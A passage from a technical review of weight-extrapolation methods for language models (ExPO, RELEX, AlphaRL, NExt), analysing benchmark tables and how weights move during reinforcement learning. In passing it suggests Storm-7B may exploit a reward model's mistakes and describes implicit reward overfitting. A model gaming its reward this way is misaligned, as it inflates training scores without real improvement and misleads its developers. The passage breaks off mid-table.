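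| 2 | 31.66 | 24.66 | 11.64 | 10.35 | 0.60 | 0.672 |

By λ = 2 the model was close to useless. Its scores on GPQA (four options per question) and MMLU-Pro (up to ten) were about what guessing would earn. But "catastrophic" overstates the losses at λ = 1.1, which were between 0.5 and 1.7 points. Some of those could be noise, since 1.7 points on IFEval is about nine of its 541 prompts. The table does rule out a gain of any useful size at the values tested.

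On MMLU-Pro, the decline in accuracy beyond the chat model's own weights (λ = 1) continued a trend visible in interpolation. Accuracy peaked at 44.17% near λ = 0.4 and was already falling at λ = 1. A quadratic through the scores at λ = 0, 0.4 and 1 predicts 29.7% at λ = 1.5 and 13.7% at λ = 2, close to the measured 29.5% and 11.6%.

On MATH, by contrast, a quadratic through the scores at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 peaks at about λ = 1.2 and predicts 54% at λ = 1.5, but the measured score was 34%. The smooth rise up to λ = 1 did not show how steeply accuracy would fall, and anyone who used the interpolated models to choose a multiplier would have chosen one that lowered accuracy.

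Accuracy may vary differently with λ in other models. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH accuracy rose from 34.6% at λ = 0.9 to 49.0% at λ = 1, which makes it a more promising candidate than Gemma for a small step beyond λ = 1, but Hu and colleagues did not extrapolate it.

Trials of the original ExPO recipe on chat models from 2025 and 2026 are scarce, partly because developers still seldom publish the SFT checkpoint. More work has tested values of λ below 1. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) merges Qwen3 models that answer directly with Qwen3 models that reason at length first, and finds no collapse anywhere between the two. Accuracy generally rose as the merge moved towards the reasoning model, but merges at λ = 0.8 for the 4-billion-weight pair and 0.7 for the 30-billion-weight pair beat the reasoning model itself while using fewer tokens. Olmo 3 would suit a proper test of ExPO because its SFT and DPO stages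 are both open to study.

### Why some lines break so soon

The most obvious possible explanation is the size of the update. Zephyr-7B's SFT update is about 28 times as long as its preference-training update, so multiplying the SFT update by 1.1 overshoots the fine-tuned weights by about 2.8 times the length of the preference-training update. ExPO's largest multiplier for released models, 1.5, extends the preference-training update by only half its length.

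Reinforcement learning can start from a pre-trained model and still change its weights very little, which makes it a useful test of whether that starting point alone causes extrapolation to fail. It evidently does not, since Wei and colleagues applied ExPO to RLVR runs that began at Qwen base models and got working mathematics models.

Chat formatting may also matter. A pre-trained model has had little training on the special tokens that separate the turns of a conversation, and SFT has to teach it when to produce the one that ends an answer. Suppose that in the middle of an answer the log-odds of the end token are −18 before SFT and −10 after it. The chance of stopping too early is then about 1% over a 300-token answer. If log-odds change in proportion to λ, they reach −6 at λ = 1.5, and about half of all such answers break off early. An error in the other direction would give answers that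 never end. Preference training starts from a model already trained on the format, so its update should change formatting much less.

Neither explanation fits Storm-7B, whose update came from preference training. Overfitting to the reward model is a more likely cause. If training has already brought a model close to exploiting the reward model's mistakes, a small step past λ = 1 is enough to make it do so. Repeated rounds of training can't be the whole reason, because Snorkel-7B and Llama3-8B-iter also had them and both improved. Moving Storm-7B back to λ = 0.9 would be a simple test. If training had already gone too far, independent judges should prefer the result.

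Update size doesn't explain Gemma's result either. Its extrapolation line starts at the pre-trained model, so the update is large, yet at λ = 1.1 it lost only a point or two while other models' scores collapsed.

### Effects on other abilities

An average over chat prompts can hide losses on other tasks. Zheng and colleagues also ran the twelve extrapolated models on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They had not chosen any of the multipliers to improve scores on these tests.

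Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose for all twelve models, by 2.0 points on average. The three Tulu models gained the most, between 3.7 and 4.7 points. No model's score changed by more than 1.2 points on any of four tests of knowledge and common sense.

Scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, fell for six of the twelve models and rose for the other six. Most of the falls were around a point, but Tulu-2-DPO-70B lost 3.2 points and Llama3-8B-iter lost 7.7, dropping from 67.3% to 59.6%. These two models had the largest AlpacaEval gain and the largest MT-Bench gain of the twelve. Someone who chose λ by chat quality and checked the result only on a chat benchmark would have missed the losses in mathematics.

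The rises also need careful interpretation. The two Zephyr models roughly doubled their GSM8K scores, from 14.0% to 28.3% and from 11.4% to 27.3%. The average change for all twelve is +1.8 points with them and −0.8 without them. A preference update of this kind is unlikely to contain that much arithmetic skill, so extrapolation may mostly have made the answers easier for the scoring program to read, as it may have done for ExMe's Qwen2-7B.

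Formatting can also lower a model's scores, as a trial from October 2026 shows. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes Evon, a 30-billion-weight model for English and Indian languages. Its developers trained an experimental version against a judge model, which raised its coding and knowledge scores but lowered its results by 24 to 38 points on four tests of finding an answer in a passage. Its answers contained the right words about as often as before, but it had started putting them in full sentences, which the tests score lower than a bare phrase.

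The developers then tried to reverse the loss by adjusting the weights directly. Moving them halfway back to the parent model recovered 41% of the loss on average. Extrapolating past the judge-trained model, by a multiplier they do not state, increased the loss by 36%. On the English version of the XQuAD test, the model lost about 23 points on top of the 38 already lost. The judge had not rewarded short answers, and extrapolating made the model even less likely to give them.

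## Measurements of how weights move during reinforcement learning

Whether weights move in a steady direction during training matters for extrapolating them past the last checkpoint. Measuring this requires checkpoints saved during the run, because a pair of released models shows only where the weights began and ended. Most such measurements come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

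### Fitting a line to each weight

Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the training step, using the checkpoints of a run. They left out weights that never changed. A weight with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 at four evenly spaced checkpoints has an R² of 1, and one with the values 0, 2, 1, 3 has an R² of 0.64.

They did this for 12 reinforcement learning runs with three algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE++ and GSPO). The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights and included Qwen and Llama designs. Eleven runs trained on reasoning problems and one on instructions that a program can check. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. These are seven of the runs and an SFT baseline:

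| Model | Training | Median R² of weights | Weights with R² above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 0.845 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | REINFORCE++ | 0.732 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSPO | 0.752 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GRPO | 0.774 | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 0.868 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO, instructions | 0.811 | 78% |
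| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 0.750 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 0.426 | 26% |

The SFT run used a different model and dataset from the RLVR runs, and its learning rate of 0.001 was a thousand times the usual rate in those runs. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between SFT and RLVR.

The weights of normalization layers, which control the size of the signals inside the network, followed a straight line less closely than the weights of other layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the normalization weights settle early in training while the others keep changing.

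The outputs also changed steadily. Wang and colleagues had the starting model write solutions to competition problems, then tracked the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to every token of those solutions. Linear fits to these log-probabilities had a median R² between 0.73 and 0.84. Tokens whose probability changed most tended to have the straightest paths. These tokens included "wait" and "but", which became steadily more likely.

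### How straight a random path looks

A weight that moves up or down at random at every step, with no preferred direction, will still wander away from its starting value, and a straight line fitted to its path will have an R² of about 0.44 on average, however long the run. That value, rather than 0, is the right benchmark for these numbers. The SFT median of 0.43 is almost the same, although weights that moved quickly and then levelled off could also produce it.

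The RLVR medians are well above this, so the weights probably drift, but the drift need not be large. If each weight drifts at a constant rate and also takes random steps, a total drift of only about 1.3 to 2 times the typical random movement is enough to produce a median R² between 0.73 and 0.87.

Single training steps are much noisier than that. Wang and colleagues report that individual gradients have a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of the run. Even a correlation this weak can add up, because drift grows in proportion to the number of steps while random movement grows with its square root. If the correlation were 0.03 at every step, drift would exceed random movement after about 1,100 steps.

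### Tests of the cause

RLVR uses very small learning rates, so the weights may not move far enough for their paths to bend. Wang and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate tenfold. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 42% to 32%, but the median R² barely changed, from 0.845 to 0.835.

AdamW, the usual optimizer, averages recent gradients, which could smooth out a jagged path, so they also tried plain gradient descent without momentum. The median was still 0.81. Earlier SFT was not necessary either, since a run that started directly from the pre-trained Qwen3-8B had the highest median.

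The remaining explanation is their own, that RLVR's rewards are noisy. The noise arises because every token of an answer gets the same credit, so training discourages a sound step if the final answer is wrong.

Reducing the noise in RLVR would be the most direct test, but scoring each token separately takes too much computation. Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT instead, in two ways:

- They flipped the sign of the loss for randomly chosen tokens, so that training pushed the model away from the correct token. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582.
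- They cut each example off at a random point and flipped the sign for the whole remaining text in some of them. The median rose to 0.568.

R² rose to a peak and then fell as the token noise increased, so noise can make paths straighter. But neither version reached 0.73, the lowest RLVR median.

The noise also slows learning, which is another possible explanation for the result. If a quarter of the tokens have the wrong sign, they cancel the effect of another quarter, and the average gradient is half as large. A model that learns more slowly may still be moving in its original direction when an ordinary SFT run would have levelled off. An SFT run with a lower learning rate would help distinguish the two explanations.

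### Two meanings of "rank-1"

Other researchers have studied whole weight matrices with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD splits a table of numbers into components that add up to the original, ordered from strongest to weakest. In each component, every row is a multiple of the same row. A table that needs only one component has rank 1. Two groups describe RLVR updates as rank-1, but they apply SVD to different tables.

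RELEX, a method by Wei and colleagues, uses a table of a weight matrix's path over time. Each row lists how far every weight in the matrix has moved from its starting value by a given checkpoint. If the table has rank 1, the weights always move in the same proportions, so the matrix moves along a straight line, though not necessarily at a steady pace.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies SVD to the update matrix itself, one checkpoint at a time. Its method is called AlphaRL. If an update matrix has rank 1, the update makes the layer respond to one pattern in its input by adding one pattern to its output. The rank describes the change in the weights at that checkpoint, not the path they took to get there.

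Two small examples show that neither property implies the other. Each update is a 2×2 matrix, with its rows separated by a slash:

| Example | Update at checkpoint 1 | Update at checkpoint 2 | One direction over time? | Rank-1 update matrices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 2, 0 / 0, 2 | yes | no |
| B | 1, 0 / 0, 0 | 1, 1 / 0, 0 | no | yes |

In example A, the second update is exactly twice the first, so the path is straight. But each matrix has two equally strong components, so keeping only one would discard half of the squared length. In example B, each matrix has a single component, but the update turns by 45 degrees between the checkpoints.

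Extrapolation with θ0 + λΔ relies on the weights moving in a straight line, so the RELEX property is the one that matters here. The formula works the same way for any rank of Δ.

### One direction over time

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps each and saved a checkpoint at every step. When they kept only the movement along each weight matrix's leading direction, the models retained nearly all of their gain in mathematics accuracy throughout the run. For most matrices, the position along that direction increased almost linearly with the training step (R² above 0.98).

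This value is higher than those for single weights partly because random movements average out over millions of weights. SVD also chooses the direction that best summarises the path, which makes even a random path look orderly. If a large matrix changed only by random steps, its position along the leading direction would follow the first quarter of a sine wave, and a straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.96.

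Other measurements from the 1.5-billion-weight model are also close to what purely random steps would give. The last two rows concern the forecast of step 500 from the first 75 steps:

| Quantity | Purely random steps | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| R² of position along the leading direction | 0.96 | above 0.98 for most matrices |
| Leading direction's share of the variance in the top five | 84% | 81% (one matrix) |
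| Direction similarity of forecast and real update | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Length of forecast update relative to real one | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Random steps alone would not teach a model mathematics, so the path probably combines a small useful drift with a much larger random movement that hardly affects the answers. This fits Shiromani's finding that real reinforcement learning updates change the outputs far more than random ones of the same length. Wei and colleagues likewise think that keeping only the leading direction helps by removing noise.

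The high R² is therefore weak evidence of a straight path. The preserved accuracy is better evidence that the leading direction contains the useful part of the update.

### One component of the update matrix

When Cai and colleagues say that one component dominates, they mean that it accounts for most of the accuracy, not most of the update's length. They took the leading component of each update matrix, stretched it to the length of the full update and added it to the starting model. Across the reinforcement learning models they tested, this recovered 99% of the trained model's accuracy on average. Other kinds of training gave very different results on the MATH-500 benchmark:

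| Training | Leading component's share of update length | Share of trained model's accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 62% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 10.5% | 56% |
| SFT | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on another model's answers | 12.6% | 1.5% |

Stretching the component is a kind of extrapolation. The component has 19.3% of the full update's length, so it has to grow about fivefold to match it. Accuracy peaked at roughly 0.7 times that stretch, or about 3.6 times the component's trained size, so part of a very small update can evidently be scaled up by a large factor before accuracy falls.

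It also makes the comparison with SFT harder to interpret. The average SFT update was about a thousand times as long as the reinforcement learning update, and its leading component had to grow 13-fold. Only 2.5% of the accuracy was recovered, which suggests that this stretching broke the model. But stretching doesn't fully explain the loss, because keeping 90% of the components still recovered only 47% of the accuracy.

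Cai and colleagues also report that the leading component changes linearly, with an average R² of 0.914. But their fit relates the component's direction to the model's accuracy, not to the training step. The direction at each checkpoint consists of thousands of numbers, and the method finds the combination of them that best tracks accuracy. Because there are far more numbers than checkpoints, even random numbers would fit closely.

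Their follow-up test is more convincing. They ranked parts of the network by R² and applied the updates for only about a third of the parts at a time. The parts with higher R² produced more of the accuracy gain.

### What the other components do

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) paused training every ten steps, replaced the accumulated weight update with only its leading component, and then resumed training. They tested this with one Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle and one Llama model on GSM8K.

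Rewards on the training problems were clearly lower than in ordinary runs, but accuracy on test problems was almost the same. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting, meaning that the other components raise the model's rewards on training problems without making it better at new ones. If so, a model's training reward is a poor guide to whether its update is worth extending.

They also extracted the leading component once, after training, from several released models. Most of these lost some of their other abilities. For Qwen2.5-7B-R1, the scores were as follows (in %), next to those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be its starting model:

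| Model | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Safety (SafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| After RLVR | 78.2 | 74.3 | 77.4 |
| Leading component only, stretched | 74.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the other components preserve these abilities, but the model had the abilities before RLVR added any of the components. The losses must come from the stretched leading component, either because it is stretched too far or because the other components normally offset its side effects. Adding the leading component without stretching it would show which explanation is right.

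They also found that the other components decline in strength almost linearly from one to the next, and take this as a sign that these components are not random noise. But a square matrix of random numbers shows nearly the same decline, so this pattern can't show whether the components are noise.

The explanation given for the strong leading component is also incomplete. The gradient from a single token is a rank-1 matrix, but an average over many tokens can have a higher rank. Single-token gradients are rank-1 in SFT too, so this property can't explain why SFT updates behave differently.

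### When a good fit fails to predict

All of the R² values above measure how well a line fits checkpoints the researchers already had, including those from the end of the run. A high value therefore does not show that the weights would keep following the line after that. For example, a straight line fits the first quarter of a sine wave with an R² of 0.96, but the curve is flat by the end while the line keeps rising.

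In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They fitted lines to the leading components of the update matrices at the first ten checkpoints, then extended the lines to predict the next five. R² was below 0 for more than half of the parameter updates, so those predictions were worse than using the average of the five later values. They conclude that much of the path is not linear, and their method, NExt, predicts it with a small neural network.

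This result shows that the lines predicted poorly, but not that the path curves. R² compares the lines' predictions with the average of the later values, which nobody making a forecast would know. If those values barely change, even a small error makes R² negative, and random movement alone could cause that. Chen and colleagues also recompute the leading component at every checkpoint, as AlphaRL does. On a perfectly straight path, this component would keep the same direction, but noise can tilt it when other components are nearly as strong.

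Chen and colleagues also found that the leading component becomes more dominant early in training, especially with LoRA. Part of the difference between LoRA and full updates comes from the measure, which divides the leading component's strength by the total strength of all components. Their LoRA updates could have at most 64 components, while a full update can have thousands.

Weights can also stop moving linearly partway through a run. Wang and colleagues found that this happened near entropy collapse, the point at which a model puts so much probability on one next token that it rarely samples others. They could not tell whether the collapse caused the change or followed it. If the collapse comes first, a line fitted to the earlier checkpoints cannot be used to predict it.

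## Forecasting later checkpoints from early ones

If weights keep drifting in one direction during RLVR, someone could stop a run early and calculate where the weights were heading. This could save a lot of computation, because each training step in a typical run by Wang and colleagues requires the model to generate about 2,000 new solutions (16 attempts at each of 128 problems) and a program to check them all. Four groups have built forecasting methods on this idea. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the direction and choose how far to move along it.

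### Two checkpoints and a straight line

The simplest method draws a line through two checkpoints of one run and extends it to a later step. Wang and colleagues tried it on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They scored forecasts for many target steps on AIME 2024, averaging over 64 sampled answers per problem. As the target step increased, accuracy rose and then fell. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy peaked near step 900 (λ = 3).

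A larger multiplier magnifies errors in the estimated direction, including those caused by random movement during training. Real training from step 300 to step 900 makes the random part of the update only about 1.7 times as large, because random steps partly cancel. Extrapolation triples both the random part and the useful drift, so the forecast for step 900 contains about 1.7 times as much random movement as the real checkpoint would.

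For a run of N training steps, Wang and colleagues recommend using the final checkpoint as θ1 and one from 20 to 30% of the way through as θ0, which skips the unstable start. With N = 300 and θ0 at step 75, reaching step 900 takes λ = 825/225, or about 3.7. If the random part of each step has a constant size, this produces only about 7% more random movement than placing θ0 at step 0. That fits their finding that the exact position of θ0 matters little. The multiplier matters much more, and they give no formula for it.

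### Alternating training and extrapolation

Periodic re-grounding keeps each jump short. It works in cycles:

1. Train normally for m steps.
2. Divide the change in the weights over those m steps by m, which gives the average change per step.
3. Add that average change n times, without computing any gradients.
4. Resume training from the new weights.

Each cycle of m real steps and n extrapolated steps, written (m, n), is an extrapolation with λ = (m + n)/m. A (100, 100) schedule has λ = 2, and a (20, 100) schedule has λ = 6. The real steps after each jump can correct some of its errors, and the next jump uses a new direction.

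Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training at equal numbers of real steps. LiveCodeBench is a set of problems from programming contests. In each cell, the first score is for ordinary training and the second for re-grounding (in %):

| Real steps | Schedule (m, n) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100, 100 | 31.7 → 33.2 | 25.4 → 29.8 | 84.2 → 86.1 | 27.1 → 26.2 | 42.1 → 43.8 |
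| 400 | 300, 600 | 33.9 → 36.7 | 26.8 → 30.1 | 85.3 → 86.6 | 28.1 → 29.1 | 43.5 → 45.6 |
| 800 | 100, 100 | 34.9 → 39.8 | 29.3 → 30.9 | 86.6 → 86.7 | 28.2 → 29.1 | 44.8 → 46.6 |
| 1,200 | 100, 100 | 38.3 → 41.2 | 30.0 → 31.2 | 86.6 → 87.3 | 28.6 → 27.6 | 45.9 → 46.8 |

Re-grounding improved every mathematics score, though only negligibly on MATH-500 at 800 steps. Code scores rose twice and fell twice, by about a point each time. On average, a re-grounded model with 200 real steps scored slightly higher than an ordinary one with 400, and a re-grounded model with 400 scored higher than an ordinary one with 800. By 1,200 steps the advantage had shrunk from about two points to one.

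The headline result is a 6.1-fold speedup. With the (20, 100) schedule, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100. The schedule ran for nine cycles of 20 real and 100 extrapolated steps, or 1,080 steps in total. Since that total is close to 1,100, an extrapolated step improved the model about as much as a real one up to this score.

For a target of 40%, Wang and colleagues report a speedup of only 1.6, using the (100, 100) schedule. That schedule reached the target after 900 real steps, so ordinary training must have needed about 1,440. The 900 or so extrapolated steps therefore replaced about 540 real ones. These ratios are also sensitive to noise because they depend on when each run reaches a target score. Between steps 800 and 1,200, ordinary training gained less than a point per 100 steps, so a one-point error in its score could change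 when it reached the target by more than 100 steps.

A 20-step segment gives a poor estimate of the run's main direction. Suppose single gradients have a correlation of 0.03 with that direction, the upper limit that Wang and colleagues report, and the rest is independent noise. The sum of 20 gradients then has a similarity of about 0.13 to the main direction, and the sum of 100 about 0.29. Multiplying such an update by six therefore mostly amplifies noise. The method still works to some extent, which is another sign that random movement does little harm in these amounts.

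A higher learning rate would also move the weights further per step. Wang and colleagues reject this alternative because accuracy fell so much when they raised the rate tenfold. But the (100, 100) schedule only doubles the distance covered per real step, so the fair comparison is with a doubled learning rate. Finding a schedule also takes compute. Each re-grounded run took roughly 700 GPU-hours, against about 2,000 for one of their ordinary runs, so three attempts would use up the saving.

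*RISE* uses the extrapolated model as a teacher to train the current model, rather than as a replacement for it. The multiplier still needs to be chosen carefully, because too large a multiplier produces a worse teacher.

### AlphaRL: extrapolating to a target accuracy

AlphaRL, the method of Cai and colleagues, uses accuracy instead of training time to decide how far to go. For each weight matrix, it works as follows:

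1. At every early checkpoint, take the leading component of the update and stretch it to the length of the full update. The component consists of an input pattern and an output pattern.
2. Record how accurate each checkpoint is on MATH-500, as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the stretched output pattern to this accuracy.
4. Read off the output pattern that corresponds to 100%.
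5. Combine it with the input pattern and add the result to the starting weights.

Suppose two numbers in the output pattern are (1.0, 2.0) at a checkpoint with 60% of the final accuracy and (1.2, 1.9) at one with 70%. The gap from 60% to 100% is four times the gap from 60% to 70%, so λ = 4 and the forecast is (1.8, 1.6). The calculation does not use the number of training steps the real run would need to reach 100%.

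The second step is a problem in practice because nobody knows the fully trained model's accuracy before training it. Someone using AlphaRL to save computation would have to guess it. Cai and colleagues also calibrated the method on test accuracy for MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks on which they report results.

They applied it to five models that they trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks in %, recalculated from the individual scores because some of the printed averages are off by up to 0.7 points:

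| Model | 10% of training | AlphaRL from 10% | 40% of training | AlphaRL from 40% | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.5 | 46.5 | 46.2 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.3 | 49.7 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3 | 64.7 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.2 | 43.7 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 56.5 |

AlphaRL's forecasts from 40% of the run came within about a point of full training on all five models, which is the basis for the claimed 2.5-fold speedup. Forecasts from 10% of the run fell 7 to 13 points short, although the target accuracy was the same. Accuracy probably rises faster per unit of weight movement early in training than later. If so, a line fitted to early checkpoints underestimates how far the weights must still move.

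Forecasts made 40% of the way through training were weaker with two other algorithms on Qwen3-8B, scoring about 2.5 points below full training on average. On AIME 2024, the forecast checkpoint for the RLOO run scored 17.9%, compared with 27.5% for full training.

### RELEX: one direction for each weight matrix

RELEX, from Wei and colleagues, uses every checkpoint in an observation window at the start of the run. For each weight matrix:

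1. Build the table of weight changes over time, with one row for each checkpoint in the window.
2. Apply SVD to this table once and keep the leading direction.
3. Measure how far along this direction each checkpoint lies. This gives one coefficient per checkpoint.
4. Fit a straight line to the coefficients against the training step, and extend it to the target step.
5. Start from the original weights and move along the leading direction by the forecast coefficient.

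If a matrix has coefficients of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 at steps 25, 50 and 75, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.038 and an intercept of 0.1, so the forecast for step 500 is 19.1. A line through only the starting point and the last checkpoint would give 20. Fitting all the checkpoints makes the slope less sensitive to noise in any one of them. RELEX fits a separate line to each matrix's coefficients, so it has no single λ for the whole model.

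The calculations are fast because the SVD of a 75-row table needs only a 75-by-75 grid of products between rows, however many weights the matrix has. The checkpoints need a lot of storage, though. Wei and colleagues saved one at every step, and 100 copies of an eight-billion-weight model in a 16-bit format take up about 1.6 terabytes.

They compared methods on three Qwen models, using 15% of a 500-step GRPO run for the two smaller ones and 20% for the largest. The average covers the MATH test and five harder sets of competition problems (all in %):

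| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: MATH | average | Qwen3-4B: MATH | average | Qwen3-8B: MATH | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 48.2 | 19.1 | 64.0 | 26.2 | 73.9 | 30.8 |
| Full training | 71.5 | 28.4 | 85.5 | 42.3 | 88.5 | 47.1 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 27.2 | 82.7 | 39.8 | 85.5 | 41.7 |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 | 26.3 | 80.7 | 36.6 | 85.0 | 41.5 |
| Two-checkpoint line | 70.4 | 28.3 | 82.8 | 40.3 | 87.2 | 43.7 |
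| RELEX | 71.6 | 30.0 | 85.6 | 43.0 | 87.4 | 46.2 |

RELEX had the best MATH score and the best average of the four forecasting methods on every model. It matched full training on MATH for the two smaller models and fell 1.1 points short on the largest. ExPO and the two-checkpoint line use the same formula here and differ only in their choice of θ0 and λ. On the smallest model, that choice made a difference of 2.7 MATH points, which is larger than RELEX's lead over the better of the two.

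Much of the accuracy gain in these results comes from the early part of a run. Forecasts for step 100 from a 75-step window, only 25 steps ahead, scored 67.8%, 79.6% and 83.7% on MATH, achieving between two thirds and five sixths of the gain from full training. Extending the same forecasts to step 500 added 3.8, 6.0 and 3.3 points.

Some comparisons also rest on few answers. The smallest model's average beat full training by 1.6 points, and its largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 4.6% to 8.8%. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, that is 21 correct answers instead of 11.

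### What RELEX gains from its simplicity

Wei and colleagues changed one part of RELEX at a time, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a 75-step window. The MATH scores are in %:

| Variant | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELEX (one direction, straight line) | 67.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| No SVD (raw weights) | 67.4 | 68.5 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| Five directions | 67.0 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
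| Ten directions | 67.4 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
| Cubic curve | 66.9 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Small neural network | 67.2 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 72.1 |

Keeping more than one direction lowered accuracy by about a point at step 500, and so did skipping the SVD. Both results fit the idea that keeping only one direction removes noise.

The cubic curve failed because its cubic term grows so fast. Step 500 is 6.7 times as far from the start as step 75, so the linear term grows by the same factor while the cubic term grows by a factor of nearly 300. A cubic term that made up just 1% of the coefficient at step 75 would make up almost a third of it at step 500. A curve flexible enough to follow small wiggles inside the window can therefore be far off outside it.

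The neural network beat the straight line at steps 300 and 500 and trailed it at the other steps, so it is not as clearly worse as Wei and colleagues suggest. Their stronger reason for preferring the line is that it has no settings to tune.

RELEX's forecast model for step 500 scored as well as the real one, even though its weights were inaccurate. The forecast update had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the real update and was 2.7 times as long. Multiplying these numbers gives about 0.95, so the forecast moved nearly the right distance along the real update, but it also moved about 2.5 times that update's length perpendicular to it.

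### When the forecasts break down

Wei and colleagues also varied the length of the observation window and extended the forecasts to step 1,000, twice the length of the real run (MATH accuracy in %):

| Model (full training) | Window (steps) | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (71.5) | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| | 75 | 71.6 | 65.7 | 68.4 |
| | 100 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
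| | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (85.5) | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| | 75 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 73.6 |
| | 100 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 61.3 |
| | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (88.5) | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| | 75 | 87.0 | 78.3 | 50.4 |
| | 100 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 82.4 |
| | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

In the table, all three models forecast from a 50-step window did worse at step 1,000 than at step 500, and Qwen3-8B fell to 22.7%, far below its accuracy before any RLVR. This contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which forecasts keep improving up to 10 to 20 times beyond the window, for example at step 1,000 from a 50-step window.

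For Qwen3-8B, a longer window solved most of the problem, raising accuracy at step 1,000 to 85.6%. This is what one would expect if noise were the cause, because a longer window averages out more of the noise and leaves a shorter distance to extrapolate.

For Qwen3-4B, by contrast, each longer window made the forecast for step 1,000 worse. The forecast from 125 steps scored 50.9%, even though it extended to only 8 times the length of its window, compared with 20 times for the 50-step window. Noise alone can't explain this, so something between steps 50 and 125 must have turned the fitted direction or made the line steeper. Wei and colleagues suggest that the leading direction is more stable in some models than in others, and propose tracking it during training to decide when to stop observing.

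On Qwen3-4B, the 50-step and 125-step windows differed in accuracy by only 0.4 points at step 500 but by 27 points at step 1,000. Accuracy at step 500 did little to predict this gap, so choosing a safe window seems to require scoring the distant forecasts, which takes no training.

Window length also affects the comparison with other methods. For each model, the main results use the window that did best at step 500 in this table. On Qwen3-8B, RELEX would have scored 84.7% with a 50-step window, below the 87.2% that the two-checkpoint line reached from 100 steps.

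Longer runs could be harder to forecast. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reports that when a seven-billion-weight Qwen model was trained with reinforcement learning, the output layer's update direction had settled by step 1,200, while the inner layers kept changing direction until about step 6,000. After that, the weights moved in the same directions by shrinking amounts. A 100-step window would miss most of the changes in direction, and a straight line fitted later would overshoot as the updates shrank. However, the study used a modified version of GRPO, and steps in different training systems are not directly comparable.

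### NExt: learning to predict the next change

Chen and colleagues, who found that straight lines predicted later components poorly, trained a small neural network to do the forecasting. Their method, NExt, has five stages:

1. Train for 150 RLVR steps with LoRA and save a checkpoint every ten steps.
2. For each checkpoint, compute the total change since the start and the change since the previous checkpoint. Where a later checkpoint exists, also compute the change over the next 50 steps. Keep only the leading component of each.
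3. Train the network to predict the 50-step change from the other two. With 15 checkpoints, ten have a known answer.
4. Apply the network to the last checkpoint, multiply the predicted change by 1.5 and add it to the weights.
5. Train for another 100 steps.

The jump in stage 4 extrapolates with λ = 1.5 along the line from the last checkpoint to the predicted one. It covers the equivalent of about 75 steps, compared with 400 or more for RELEX.

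The whole procedure takes 250 real steps. Chen and colleagues compared it with GRPO runs of 250 and 400 steps and with two linear methods. One is AlphaRL. The other, which they call RL-Extra, extends all the weights linearly and appears to be the two-checkpoint method. The scores are average accuracy in %, over five mathematics benchmarks for the two larger models and two for the smaller ones:

| Model | GRPO with LoRA, 250 steps | GRPO, 250 steps | GRPO, 400 steps | AlphaRL, 250 steps | RL-Extra, 250 steps | NExt, 250 steps |
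|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
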